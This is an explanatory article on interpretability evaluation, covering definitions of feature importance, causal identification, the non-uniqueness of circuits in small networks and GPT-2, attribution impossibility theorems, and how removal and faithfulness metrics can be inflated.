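| What would happen if someone changed the feature in the world? | Neither, without further assumptions |

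### Five ways to be irrelevant

Many disagreements about importance come from using one word for several properties. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines each property by what it means for a feature to lack it. The table applies these definitions to the two barometers, assuming that the station uses f.

| Kind of importance | A feature is irrelevant if | First barometer | Second barometer |
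|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing it never changes the model's output | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Marginal statistical | It carries no information about the outcome by itself | Relevant | Relevant |
| Conditional statistical | It adds no information to the other features | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Risk-based | The best model without it does as well as the best model with it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
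| Causal | Setting it to different values doesn't change the outcome | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

A removal test with marginal replacement is evidence about functional importance. A retraining test is closer to measuring risk-based importance, because the new model can learn to rely on other features in place of the missing one.

A feature can also be important in one sense but not in another. In the XOR model with coin-flip inputs, each input is irrelevant in the marginal sense but relevant in the conditional one. If losing a job leads to default only by causing missed payments, job loss is a cause of default but adds no information about default once the missed payments are known.

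Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten kinds of data to compare methods. In one kind, six recorded features were noisy measurements of hidden variables that caused the outcome. All six features were relevant under the first four definitions but irrelevant under the causal definition. So if methods based on the first four definitions agreed that a feature was relevant, that would not be evidence that it caused the outcome.

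Importance methods also disagreed on data from 461 tumour samples, using a model that predicted whether each tumour was ductal or lobular from 300 molecular features. Integrated gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probability changed sharply with its level, but a knockoff test for conditional importance didn't identify it as important. The model's prediction hardly changed with the level of one microRNA, a small molecule that helps regulate genes, yet the knockoff test gave it high importance. Either result might justify a laboratory experiment, but neither shows that changing the molecule would affect a tumour.

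### What a claim about the world needs

The most direct evidence about causes comes from an experiment on the world. Raskutti and colleagues prove that marginal statistical importance and causal importance coincide when the feature's value is assigned at random, the recorded outcome is the one that this value produces, and every value of interest has some chance of being assigned. If the station set its needles at random, storms would be equally common at every setting, which would show that the needles have no effect. A bank can't make borrowers miss payments at random, but it could measure the effect of payment reminders by sending them to a random half of borrowers and comparing default rates.

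Without an experiment, researchers need a causal graph and measurements of the common causes. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the familiar example of ice cream sales, which rise and fall with drownings because both depend on the weather. Suppose that half of all days are hot. Sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool ones, and someone drowns on 10% of hot days and 2% of cool ones, whatever the sales. An accurate model that receives only the sales figures gives these probabilities of a drowning:

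- High sales: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084
- Low sales: 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036

Changing the sales input more than halves the prediction, but closing the ice cream stands would save nobody. If the model also receives the temperature, it can give 0.10 on hot days and 0.02 on cool days, and changing the sales has no effect. When a set of recorded variables z accounts for all the common causes, researchers can calculate the effect of setting x to a value v from ordinary records:

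E[y | do(x = v)] = Σ_z P(z) E[y | x = v, z]

The "do" means someone sets x rather than observing it. With temperature as z, the result is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06 for both high and low sales.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, changing one feature alters a model's output on average if and only if that feature is a direct cause of the outcome in the world. All the relevant variables must be among the features, and no feature can be an effect of the outcome. The patterns of independence in the data must match the causal graph, and the model must reproduce the data's conditional probabilities exactly. Changing an indirect cause does not alter the output, because the features between it and the outcome stay fixed. If the bank in the earlier example recorded both job loss and missed payments, this test would miss job loss.

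The barometer example doesn't meet these conditions. The records leave out air pressure, and they contain no days with readings of (1, 0), so they don't define a probability of a storm on such days that the model could reproduce. High accuracy on held-out data can't fix either problem.

Cheng and colleagues also consider data with unrecorded causes. A feature that changes the output may then be a proxy, meaning a recorded effect of an unrecorded cause, as each barometer is. Cheng and colleagues accept proxies as stand-ins for causes when explaining a model. But anyone planning to change the outcome has to tell proxies from causes, and the model's response doesn't distinguish them. Some features that are neither causes nor proxies can also change the output. Testing whether a feature is independent of the outcome removes some of these false positives, but not all.

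Even a correct causal graph may leave important quantities undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 1.2 and D = 1. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values, and about 1.5% with the second. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as a study of how long patients remain infectious.

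## When several explanations pass the same test

In the epidemic example, the case counts uniquely determine the early growth rate but not β or D, so statisticians would call only the growth rate identifiable. Similarly, two explanations of a model may pass every test a researcher runs and still describe different computations.

### Questions, candidates and a measure of fit

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whether an explanation is identifiable depends on three choices:

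- The questions put to the model, such as what it outputs when a researcher sets one internal part to zero. Some questions can count more than others.
- The explanations allowed, such as all sets of three features or all circuits. A circuit here is a subset of a network's parts and connections that supposedly does a particular job.
- The measure of fit, which turns the gap between the model's answer and the explanation's answer into a number.

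Let M(q) be the model's answer to question q, S_e(q) the answer that explanation e predicts, and D the measure of fit. The error of e is the average over the questions:

L(e) = E_q[D(M(q), S_e(q))]

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one allowed candidate has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the researcher has declared harmless in advance.

Changing any of the three choices can change the result. In the original loan model, the full application gives an estimate of 0.80. Keeping only the missed payments gives 0.60, and keeping income as well gives 0.70. Both sets fit perfectly if we measure whether the bank still refuses, but the set with income fits better if we measure how close the estimate is to 0.80.

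Even a unique best explanation can be bad if its error is high. Two different explanations can both be right if one is more detailed than the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so it can't be unique across levels. The harder cases are explanations that describe different computations for the same behaviour at the same level.

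### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. The allowed explanations are the four possible circuits: neither part, A alone, B alone, and both. Each circuit sets the parts it leaves out to 0 and predicts that intervening on them changes nothing.

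An isolation test checks only whether a circuit reproduces the network's output. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass, so the test can't single out one explanation. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the one with both parts, which is the only one that describes the whole network, and still leaves A alone and B alone. No rule that treats A and B alike can choose between those two, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

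Intervening on single parts reveals which explanation is correct. The table shows how often each circuit predicts the wrong output if X equals 1 in half of the cases.

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

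Setting A to 1 makes the network output 1 for every input. The circuit with B alone predicts that the output equals X, which is wrong when X is 0. Setting A to 0 leaves the output equal to X because B carries the signal, but the circuit with A alone predicts 0. Only the circuit with both parts predicts the output correctly under both interventions.

If at least one candidate explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can rule out some of the perfect explanations but can't add new ones. But in larger networks, redundant pathways may work only on some inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will tell them apart.

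### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every circuit. Their main example computes XOR using two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. A network can compute XOR in many ways. One is to work out "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ and x₂", then check that the first is true and the second is false. Another is to work out "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", then check whether either is true.

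They searched in two directions. In the first, they ran every circuit as if it were a complete network and kept those that made no errors. For each circuit they kept, they listed the combinations of logic gates that its neurons could be computing, given their activity.

In the second, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons whose states matched the intermediate steps. They checked each match with interchange interventions, which copy an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. In a perfect match, the output always changes as the algorithm predicts.

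| Criterion | Explanations that met it perfectly |
|---|---|
| The circuit computes XOR by itself | 85 circuits |
| The logic gates are consistent with the neurons' activity | 45,543 interpretations, or about 536 per circuit |
| Interchange interventions have the predicted effect | 159 matches, with some for each algorithm |

Preferring the sparsest explanation didn't single one out either. Interchange interventions had worked in the two-pathway example because only four circuits were allowed. Here there were far more candidates, and many remained after the same kind of intervention.

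Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpretation. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline was no longer clear after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

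These counts probably overstate the number of truly different explanations, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection that hardly matters. XOR is also easy to imitate, since it has only four input combinations. Even so, the two algorithms conflict, and both passed the strictest test.

### Two circuits in GPT-2

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a language model. The researchers searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do the task in which Mary and John go to the store, and penalised each new search for reusing connections from earlier circuits. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the model's total. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit scored the correct name above the other name in every case. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the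 connections in either circuit.

The researchers argue that neither circuit is a backup and that both operate when the model runs normally. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that both circuits can do the task. The search selected connections that work well when everything else is set to zero. The model never normally runs that way, so the search may have assembled circuits that the intact model doesn't use.

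The two circuits may not be independent either. Removing the first left the model with 46% accuracy, no better than guessing between the two names, although 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or other active connections interfere with the second circuit.

### Seven choices an analyst has to make

Two analysts can reach different explanations of the same model without either making a mistake. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens for the same name task in GPT-2 small. The study varied seven choices: the search method, the method for switching parts off, the source of the altered text, the score, the rule for setting the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation.

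The search ran with 15,840 combinations of choices, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the size rule. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement named the part of the network that mattered most (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, named early layers, and the second most common, from 28.5%, named late layers.

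| Comparison | Pairs of analyses with different statements |
|---|---|
| All choices free to vary | 73.2% |
| Same score | 59.4% |
| Statement gives only the layers | 57.3% |
| Statement gives only the layers, circuits of the same size | 27.1% |

Agreeing on a score reduced disagreement more than agreeing on any of the other six choices. Much of the remaining disagreement came from circuit size. The circuits were still informative, because random circuits disagreed about the layers in 38.2% of pairs of the same size.

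*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that structurally different circuits can carry out the same computation, which would make some of these disagreements superficial. Mahale checked for this by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. The circuits' agreement was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Part of that low agreement reflects poor fit, though. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. Circuits that barely do the task are weak alternative explanations. The largest circuits were about 95% accurate, and all of them produced the same statement. The study covers only one model and one task, so the percentages may not apply to others.

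### What attributions can't tell about nearby inputs

Attribution scores can also fail to identify how a model behaves near an input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, or its average output if the baseline is a set of inputs.
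- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Together, the properties fix the scores of any model that adds up separate contributions. If feature i contributes fᵢ(xᵢ) and its baseline value is x′ᵢ, its score must be

fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

The score depends on the function's values at only two points, so it contains no information about the function's shape between them. The table shows how much the requested amount adds to the estimated probability of default in three invented loan models.

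| Requested amount | Flat model | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $9,500 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| $10,000 (applicant) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Every complete and linear method gives the requested amount a score of 0.10 in all three models. But an applicant who asked for $500 less would see no change with the first model, a lower estimate with the second and a higher one with the third. The applicant therefore can't use the score to predict how asking for less would change the estimate.

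The theorem covers any rule that uses the scores to judge a claim about the model near the input, such as "a smaller request would lower the estimate". Sensitivity is the chance that the rule accepts the claim when it is true, and specificity is the chance that it rejects the claim when it is false. Both are worst cases over the models allowed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

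which is no better than guessing. In the example, a rule that accepts the claim with probability r must do so for both the rising and the falling model. It is then right with probability r for the first and 1 − r for the second, which add up to 1.

The argument applies only to models flexible enough to take different shapes near the input while keeping the same scores, as neural networks easily can. The baseline must also extend beyond the inputs in question, so that changes elsewhere can compensate for changes near the input. A linear model isn't flexible enough because its slope is the same everywhere. Dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from the baseline therefore gives the slope near the input too.

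Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it shows that these methods can fail but not how often they fail on the networks people train in practice. The scores are still correct, since the requested amount adds 0.10 compared with the baseline in all three models.

The theorem applies only to methods that are both complete and linear. The plain gradient isn't complete, and in the example it distinguishes the three models, with slopes of 0, 0.05 and −0.05 per $1,000, but it describes only very small changes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for scoring a model's internal parts that is neither complete nor linear. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing except their sum. The theorem's proof of failure doesn't apply to these methods, but that doesn't show that they work.

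Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. The applicant's question needs only one more run, with a request of $9,500. Broader questions need more runs, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of features. A researcher who tests a fine grid of inputs can still miss a sudden change between them, unless there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

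### Whether there has to be one explanation

Some researchers believe that a network runs one particular algorithm and that an explanation should recover it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses two studies that proposed apparently valid but mutually inconsistent mechanisms for the same model. If the model has only one mechanism, at least one of the studies must be wrong.

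Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between such explanations by qualities that philosophers of science associate with truth. These include simplicity, success in predicting new observations, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if small edits to it can't raise

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures its complexity. This penalises explanations that researchers have patched to fit awkward results. It can't settle the two-pathway example, though, because A alone and B alone are equally complex and fit the ordinary outputs equally well.

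Audits are a more practical reason to want a single answer. Mahale argues that a company's account of its system is worth filing only if a second analyst would file a compatible one.

The pragmatic view is that several explanations can be acceptable if they help people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, on which researchers can choose what to explain, but which explanations are best is a matter of fact once they have fixed the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of fit. If several are tied, the researchers should report them all.

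People who take the pragmatic view can accept rival explanations that agree about everything they plan to do, but they still need further tests when the explanations disagree about a planned intervention. In the two-pathway network, explanations based on A alone and B alone predict ordinary outputs equally well. But an engineer who believed the explanation based on A and switched off A to stop the behaviour would find that it continued unchanged.

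### Tests that narrow the set

Replacing internal values with realistic ones instead of zeros can help narrow the set of explanations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other questions also had almost no effect, and their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model relied on this activity, but there was no evidence that the activity carried information about a particular city, even though the zeroing result seemed to show that it did.

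In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying Simba to reach the answer Scar. Copying in the values of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is Simba made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar". This kind of replacement changed which answer ranked higher in 28 of 32 cases across three models.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 selected neurons in each case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. Such alternatives were more common when the model's original lead was small. In the other 11 cases, every pair of successful subsets shared at least one neuron, although neurons outside those 12 might have provided alternatives.

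Researchers can also restrict the explanations they allow, which helps only if the restriction is true of the network. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a network's high-level factors can be uniquely identified, apart from trivial differences. One assumption is that each factor has low-level variables that uniquely influence it and are uniquely influenced by it.

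Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, choose interventions systematically:

1. List the candidate explanations that fit the ordinary observations.
2. Find an intervention, within a cost limit, for which at least two candidates predict different results.
3. Run it and discard the candidates that were wrong.
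4. Repeat until no intervention within the limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the true explanation was on the original list, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the result of every intervention within the limit, including those nobody ran. The candidates may still disagree about interventions beyond the limit. If no candidates remain, the true explanation wasn't on the list.

The researchers tested the procedure on networks that read images of three-digit numbers in which ink colour tracked digit size. Ordinary networks made no errors on held-out images, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from labels based on its shape 26% of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to determine what a network was reading, and its guarantee held whenever the true explanation was on the list.

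In some networks, the signal bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. The procedure could then give a false guarantee about interventions on that unit without warning. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

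## Checking whether a high score is deserved

A high removal score can mean that an attribution method ranked the features well, or that it favoured features whose replacement values are unlike the training data and distort the model's output. Suppose a bank's neural network ignores age for every applicant between 18 and 90. Its training data contained no age of 0, and entering one happens to lower its estimate by 0.60. Replacing an applicant's four missed payments with zero lowers the estimate by only 0.50. A deletion test that fills in zeros therefore gives a higher score to a ranking that puts age first, although no real applicant's age affects the estimate.

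### Training a method on its own test

A method trained to raise its score on a test will tend to find quirks like this one. In October 2026, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* presented Ra-NEM, which optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to score every pixel. For each training image, the procedure draws a set size k at random, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels, and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or random noise. It then adjusts the scoring network to raise the classifier's probability for its original label. The average over random sizes estimates the insertion area:

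Insertion area ≈ (1/|J|) Σ_{k ∈ J} p(top k pixels kept)

Here J is the random sample of set sizes, and p is the probability of the original label.

The researchers argue that anyone who accepts these areas as a measure of faithfulness has good reason to optimise them, since people using other methods pursue the same goal through indirect heuristics. They also prove that if the best set of features of each size contains all the smaller best sets, then the ranking with the best area has the best k features at the top for every k. They concede that many real models don't meet this condition, but point out that anyone who uses a single heat map already assumes it.

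The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. The last three columns are for one network, ConvNeXt, with different replacement rules.

| Method | Average over four networks | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |

Ra-NEM came first on three of the four networks. On the fourth, VGG16, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. The researchers suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking from what it learned in training, while most of the other methods work on each image's output directly.

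Ra-NEM kept its lead under all three replacement rules, but its training used the same kinds of replacement. It also did well on a different measure, the share of an image that has to change before the label changes (17% on ResNet-50, against 24% for RISE), but that test filled in zeros, as the training also did. Ra-NEM also passed a version of the weight-randomisation check from the first section. However, a scoring network that had only learned to outline objects would probably pass too, because it takes the classifier's internal features as input, and randomising the weights scrambles them.

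*Learn to Rank*, another method that learns to produce rankings, improved all its reported scores with three rounds of refinement on each test image. For either method, a removal test would be stronger evidence if its replacement rule had not been used in training or refinement.

### Reaching the same output by another route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, investigated the rankings produced by optimising the insertion area without restraint. They fitted a separate set of nested masks to each image, keeping from 10% to 90% of the pixels. On VGG16, the resulting rankings had an insertion area of 0.729, compared with 0.487 for the best established method. Their deletion area was worse than that of any established method in the comparison.

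They then ran the procedure on completely black images, targeting each possible label in turn. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of labels, depending on the network. A black image contains no evidence for any label, but the mask can mix black with a different replacement colour at each pixel, which is enough to draw a pattern that the classifier recognises.

Zhang and McMillan use the term pathway rerouting for cases where an altered image gets the original label through different internal features from those that supported it in the original image. They measure it using channels, which are internal parts of an image network that each respond to one kind of pattern:

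1. On the original image, find the channel whose removal lowers the label's probability most, and set it to zero.
2. Repeat until the probability has fallen to half its original value.
3. Run the insertion test with those channels held at zero.
4. Divide the resulting area by the ordinary insertion area to get ρ.

If the area falls from 0.50 to 0.20, ρ is 0.4. If it falls from 0.80 to 0.64, ρ is 0.8, so most of the score remains without the channels that mattered for the original image.

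Their proposed correction, ClipGrad, cancels any optimisation step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. A looser version only stops units that were inactive on the original image from becoming more active. The table shows results for VGG16.

| Ranking | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | ρ | Black images given the requested label |
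|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | Not tested |
| Optimised without restraint | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 94.7% |
| Strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.1% |
| Looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.1% |
| One-sided ClipGrad | 0.557 | 0.080 | 0.424 | 95.2% |

Setting the same number of random channels to zero left ρ at about 0.99 or higher for every method, so the choice of channels mattered, not just their number. On ResNet-50, ρ was 0.822 without restraint and at most 0.458 for every other method in the main comparison.

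A high ρ shows that other channels are enough to produce the label, but not that the original channels were inactive. Both groups may have been active, as in the OR model. Separate measurements support rerouting. The unrestrained masks moved the network's internal activations much further from their original values than the other methods did. A low ρ doesn't prove that a ranking's high score is deserved, either. The one-sided version of ClipGrad had an ordinary ρ but still produced the requested label from almost every black image.

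The measure also separated methods poorly on a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan removed image patches instead of channels. The unrestrained rankings had a ρ of 0.453, slightly lower than the values for two established methods. Zhang and McMillan recommend reporting ρ or the black-image test alongside the insertion area, but set no threshold for ρ above which a ranking fails. They did not test Ra-NEM, so it is unclear whether its high scores involve rerouting.

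### Raising the score by changing the model

Someone who controls the model can raise its scores without touching the ranking. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this for comprehensiveness and the sufficiency score. They put a detector in front of a text classifier and trained it to tell apart three kinds of input:

- For a full text, the original classifier answers as usual.
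- For the highlighted words alone, the wrapped model gives the original label a probability of 1.
- For a text without its highlighted words, it gives the original label a probability of 0.

The detector also has to recognise which label the highlighted words came from, so with two labels it sorts inputs into five categories. Suppose the classifier is 0.7 confident that a review is positive, and 0.4 confident without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapped model gives 0 instead of 0.4, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. The label and the highlighted words stay the same.

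The table shows Hsia and colleagues' results on film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens highlighted. They reverse the sign of the sufficiency score, but the table follows the earlier sections, where lower is better.

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency score, original | Sufficiency score, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
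| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Randomly chosen words scored better on the wrapped model than LIME's choices did on the original. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency equals m(r)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ, which can't exceed 1 because it is the difference between two probabilities. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, wrapping the model raised this difference for LIME from 0.16 to 1.00.

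The wrapped model loses confidence when the highlighted words are missing because the detector recognises the altered text. The scores describe this behaviour correctly, but the drop in confidence is unrelated to how the classifier labelled the full text. The trick requires control of the model, so it threatens comparisons between models more than comparisons between rankings on one fixed model.

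A separate judge model can also give undeserved high scores. EVAL-X trains a judge on texts with random words missing, then checks whether it can predict the right label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the words in each review that were most typical of training reviews with the predicted label, using no other information about the classifier. With 100 words highlighted, the judge was right 92.4% of the time, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. The judge could infer the label from these words whether or not the classifier had relied on them.

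### Tests with known answers

A tester can check both a ranking and the test itself on cases where the important features are known. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure from Bastings and colleagues for planting a shortcut in text data. The tester adds a word to the training texts so that the word predicts the label, confirms that the trained model uses it, and then checks whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. The confirmation matters because a model may ignore the planted word if the rest of the text is informative enough, in which case a method would be right to rank the word low.

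Another check is to vary the strength of the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) compares image classifiers trained with a shortcut at four different rates. As a classifier relies more on the shortcut, its accuracy on images without the shortcut falls, and attributions to real concepts in the image should fall too. On a dataset of faces, attributions from one method, PCBM, instead tended to grow as this accuracy fell (correlation −0.84). At the highest shortcut rate, the simple model that PCBM fits to the classifier produced arbitrarily large weights. On a second dataset, the correlation was −0.28, which could easily be chance.

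Known answers also help when a ranking scores badly, because the test may be too weak to detect a good ranking. Xie and Al-Moubayed faced this problem in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026). They used a sparse autoencoder to extract internal features from GPT-2 small, and trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from those features. They ranked the features with SHAP and other methods, then switched features off or turned them up inside GPT-2 and measured its score for "wonderful" as the next word minus its score for "awful".

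On ordinary sentences, the rankings matched the measured effects weakly at best. The match also depended on which features were tested, so one small draw could make the same ranking look useful or misleading. With a small neural classifier, the correlation between the size of the SHAP scores and the size of the effects was −0.30 for one random draw of 20 features, but 0.21 for all 116 candidates. Across ten draws of 20, it averaged 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

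Pairs of sentences that differed in one known way were used to check whether the test could detect a good ranking at all. Some pairs were made by deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence, and others by adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. The table gives results for SHAP scores calculated separately for each sentence.

| Check | Word deleted | Word added | Chance level |
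|---|---|---|---|
| The output moved in the expected direction | 77% | 70% | 50% |
| A feature whose activity changed outranked one whose activity did not | 52.0% | 79.2% | 50% |
| Correlation between SHAP scores and the effects of switching features off | 0.254 | 0.536 | 0 |

The output followed most of the known edits, so a low score can be evidence about the ranking. The result for added words shows that the test can detect a ranking that works, so the near-chance result for deleted words is more likely due to a failure of the ranking than to an insensitive test. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence, possibly because a deletion changes many features slightly.

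The position of the words could also explain the result. The researchers read the features only at the last token, and the added clause put the sentiment word right beside it, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence. Adding the clause at the beginning instead would show how much position matters.

The design of such a test can also determine its result in advance. If SHAP uses the original sentence as its background, its scores become proportional to the change in activity, so the ranking looks excellent. If the comparison features are those with the highest average SHAP scores, a ranking by average SHAP score has to fail. Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided both problems by taking the background data from the training set and choosing the comparison features at random.

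### When metrics disagree

Attribution methods can agree with one another and still rank features incorrectly. In the GPT-2 study, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but matched the measured effects poorly. Evaluation metrics also often rank attribution methods differently. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that scored highest on one metric often scored lowest on another.

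*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, November 2026) compares 15 attribution methods using nine metrics, three image datasets and two classifiers. The table shows averages for four of the methods. Monotonicity correlation measures whether features with higher scores have larger effects, and the pointing game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. "Generated path" is a version of integrated gradients that replaces the straight line from a black image with a path produced by a generative model.

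| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated path | **0.136** | 0.335 | 0.277 | 0.792 |
| Expected gradients | 0.174 | **0.372** | 0.295 | 0.774 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 | **0.375** | 0.690 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.220 | **0.840** |

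A different method ranks first on each metric, so a report that gives only one metric could support any of the four methods. A good score on the pointing game can also have little to do with the classifier's decision. Guided backpropagation put its top pixel on the object 84% of the time, but its maps were almost identical whichever class the researchers asked it to explain.

The main question was whether generated paths improve attributions. The new method had a deletion area of 0.136, compared with 0.264 for ordinary integrated gradients, but it changed both the shape of the path and the starting image, from black to noise. Kavak and Wachinger drew a straight line from a random noise image, with no generative model, and got 0.127, so the starting image explains the gain better than the path does. Averaging over 16 noise images lowered the area to 0.090 and gave the best result of all 15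 methods on seven of the nine metrics.

Even this comparison may have favoured noise over black, because the tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is probably closer to the average of the noise images than to black. Any such bias matters less for the comparison with generated paths, since those also started from noise.

The choice of metric can also determine which results a study reports. In Mahale's study of circuits in GPT-2, a rule for choosing the circuit's size discarded 0.3% of the analyses that used comprehensiveness and 77.9% of those that used sufficiency. Readers need to know how many cases a report left out and why.

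### Judging an invented report

Suppose a vendor offers the bank a new attribution method for a neural network with 30 input columns, including age. In the vendor's report on 500 refused applicants, setting the method's top three columns to zero lowered the estimated probability of default by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.30 for SHAP's top three. The vendor trained the method on this same test, using earlier applications, and concludes that the method "finds the true reasons for refusals".

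The comparison favours the vendor's method, because its training used zeros while SHAP simulated missing values with data from other applicants. If age is often in the top three, part of the 0.42 may also be the network's reaction to an applicant aged 0. The report leaves out several controls:

| Missing control | What it would check |
|---|---|
| Random sets of three columns, and the best of many random sets | How far the estimate falls without a good ranking |
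| The same test with typical values and with values from other applicants | Whether the advantage depends on zeros |
| The number of refusals that the removal reverses | Whether the columns were necessary for the decision |
| An isolation test of the same columns | Whether they were sufficient for it |
| The spread across applicants, and any cases left out | Whether the average hides failures or luck |
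| A copy of the network trained with a planted column | Whether the method finds a feature that is known to matter |

The checklist from Sarpong and Commey would expose some of these gaps, since it covers the replacement rule, the uncertainty, a check with randomised weights or labels, and a measure of stability. None of its ten items covers whether the method was trained on the score used in the report to evaluate it, so the bank has to ask that separately.

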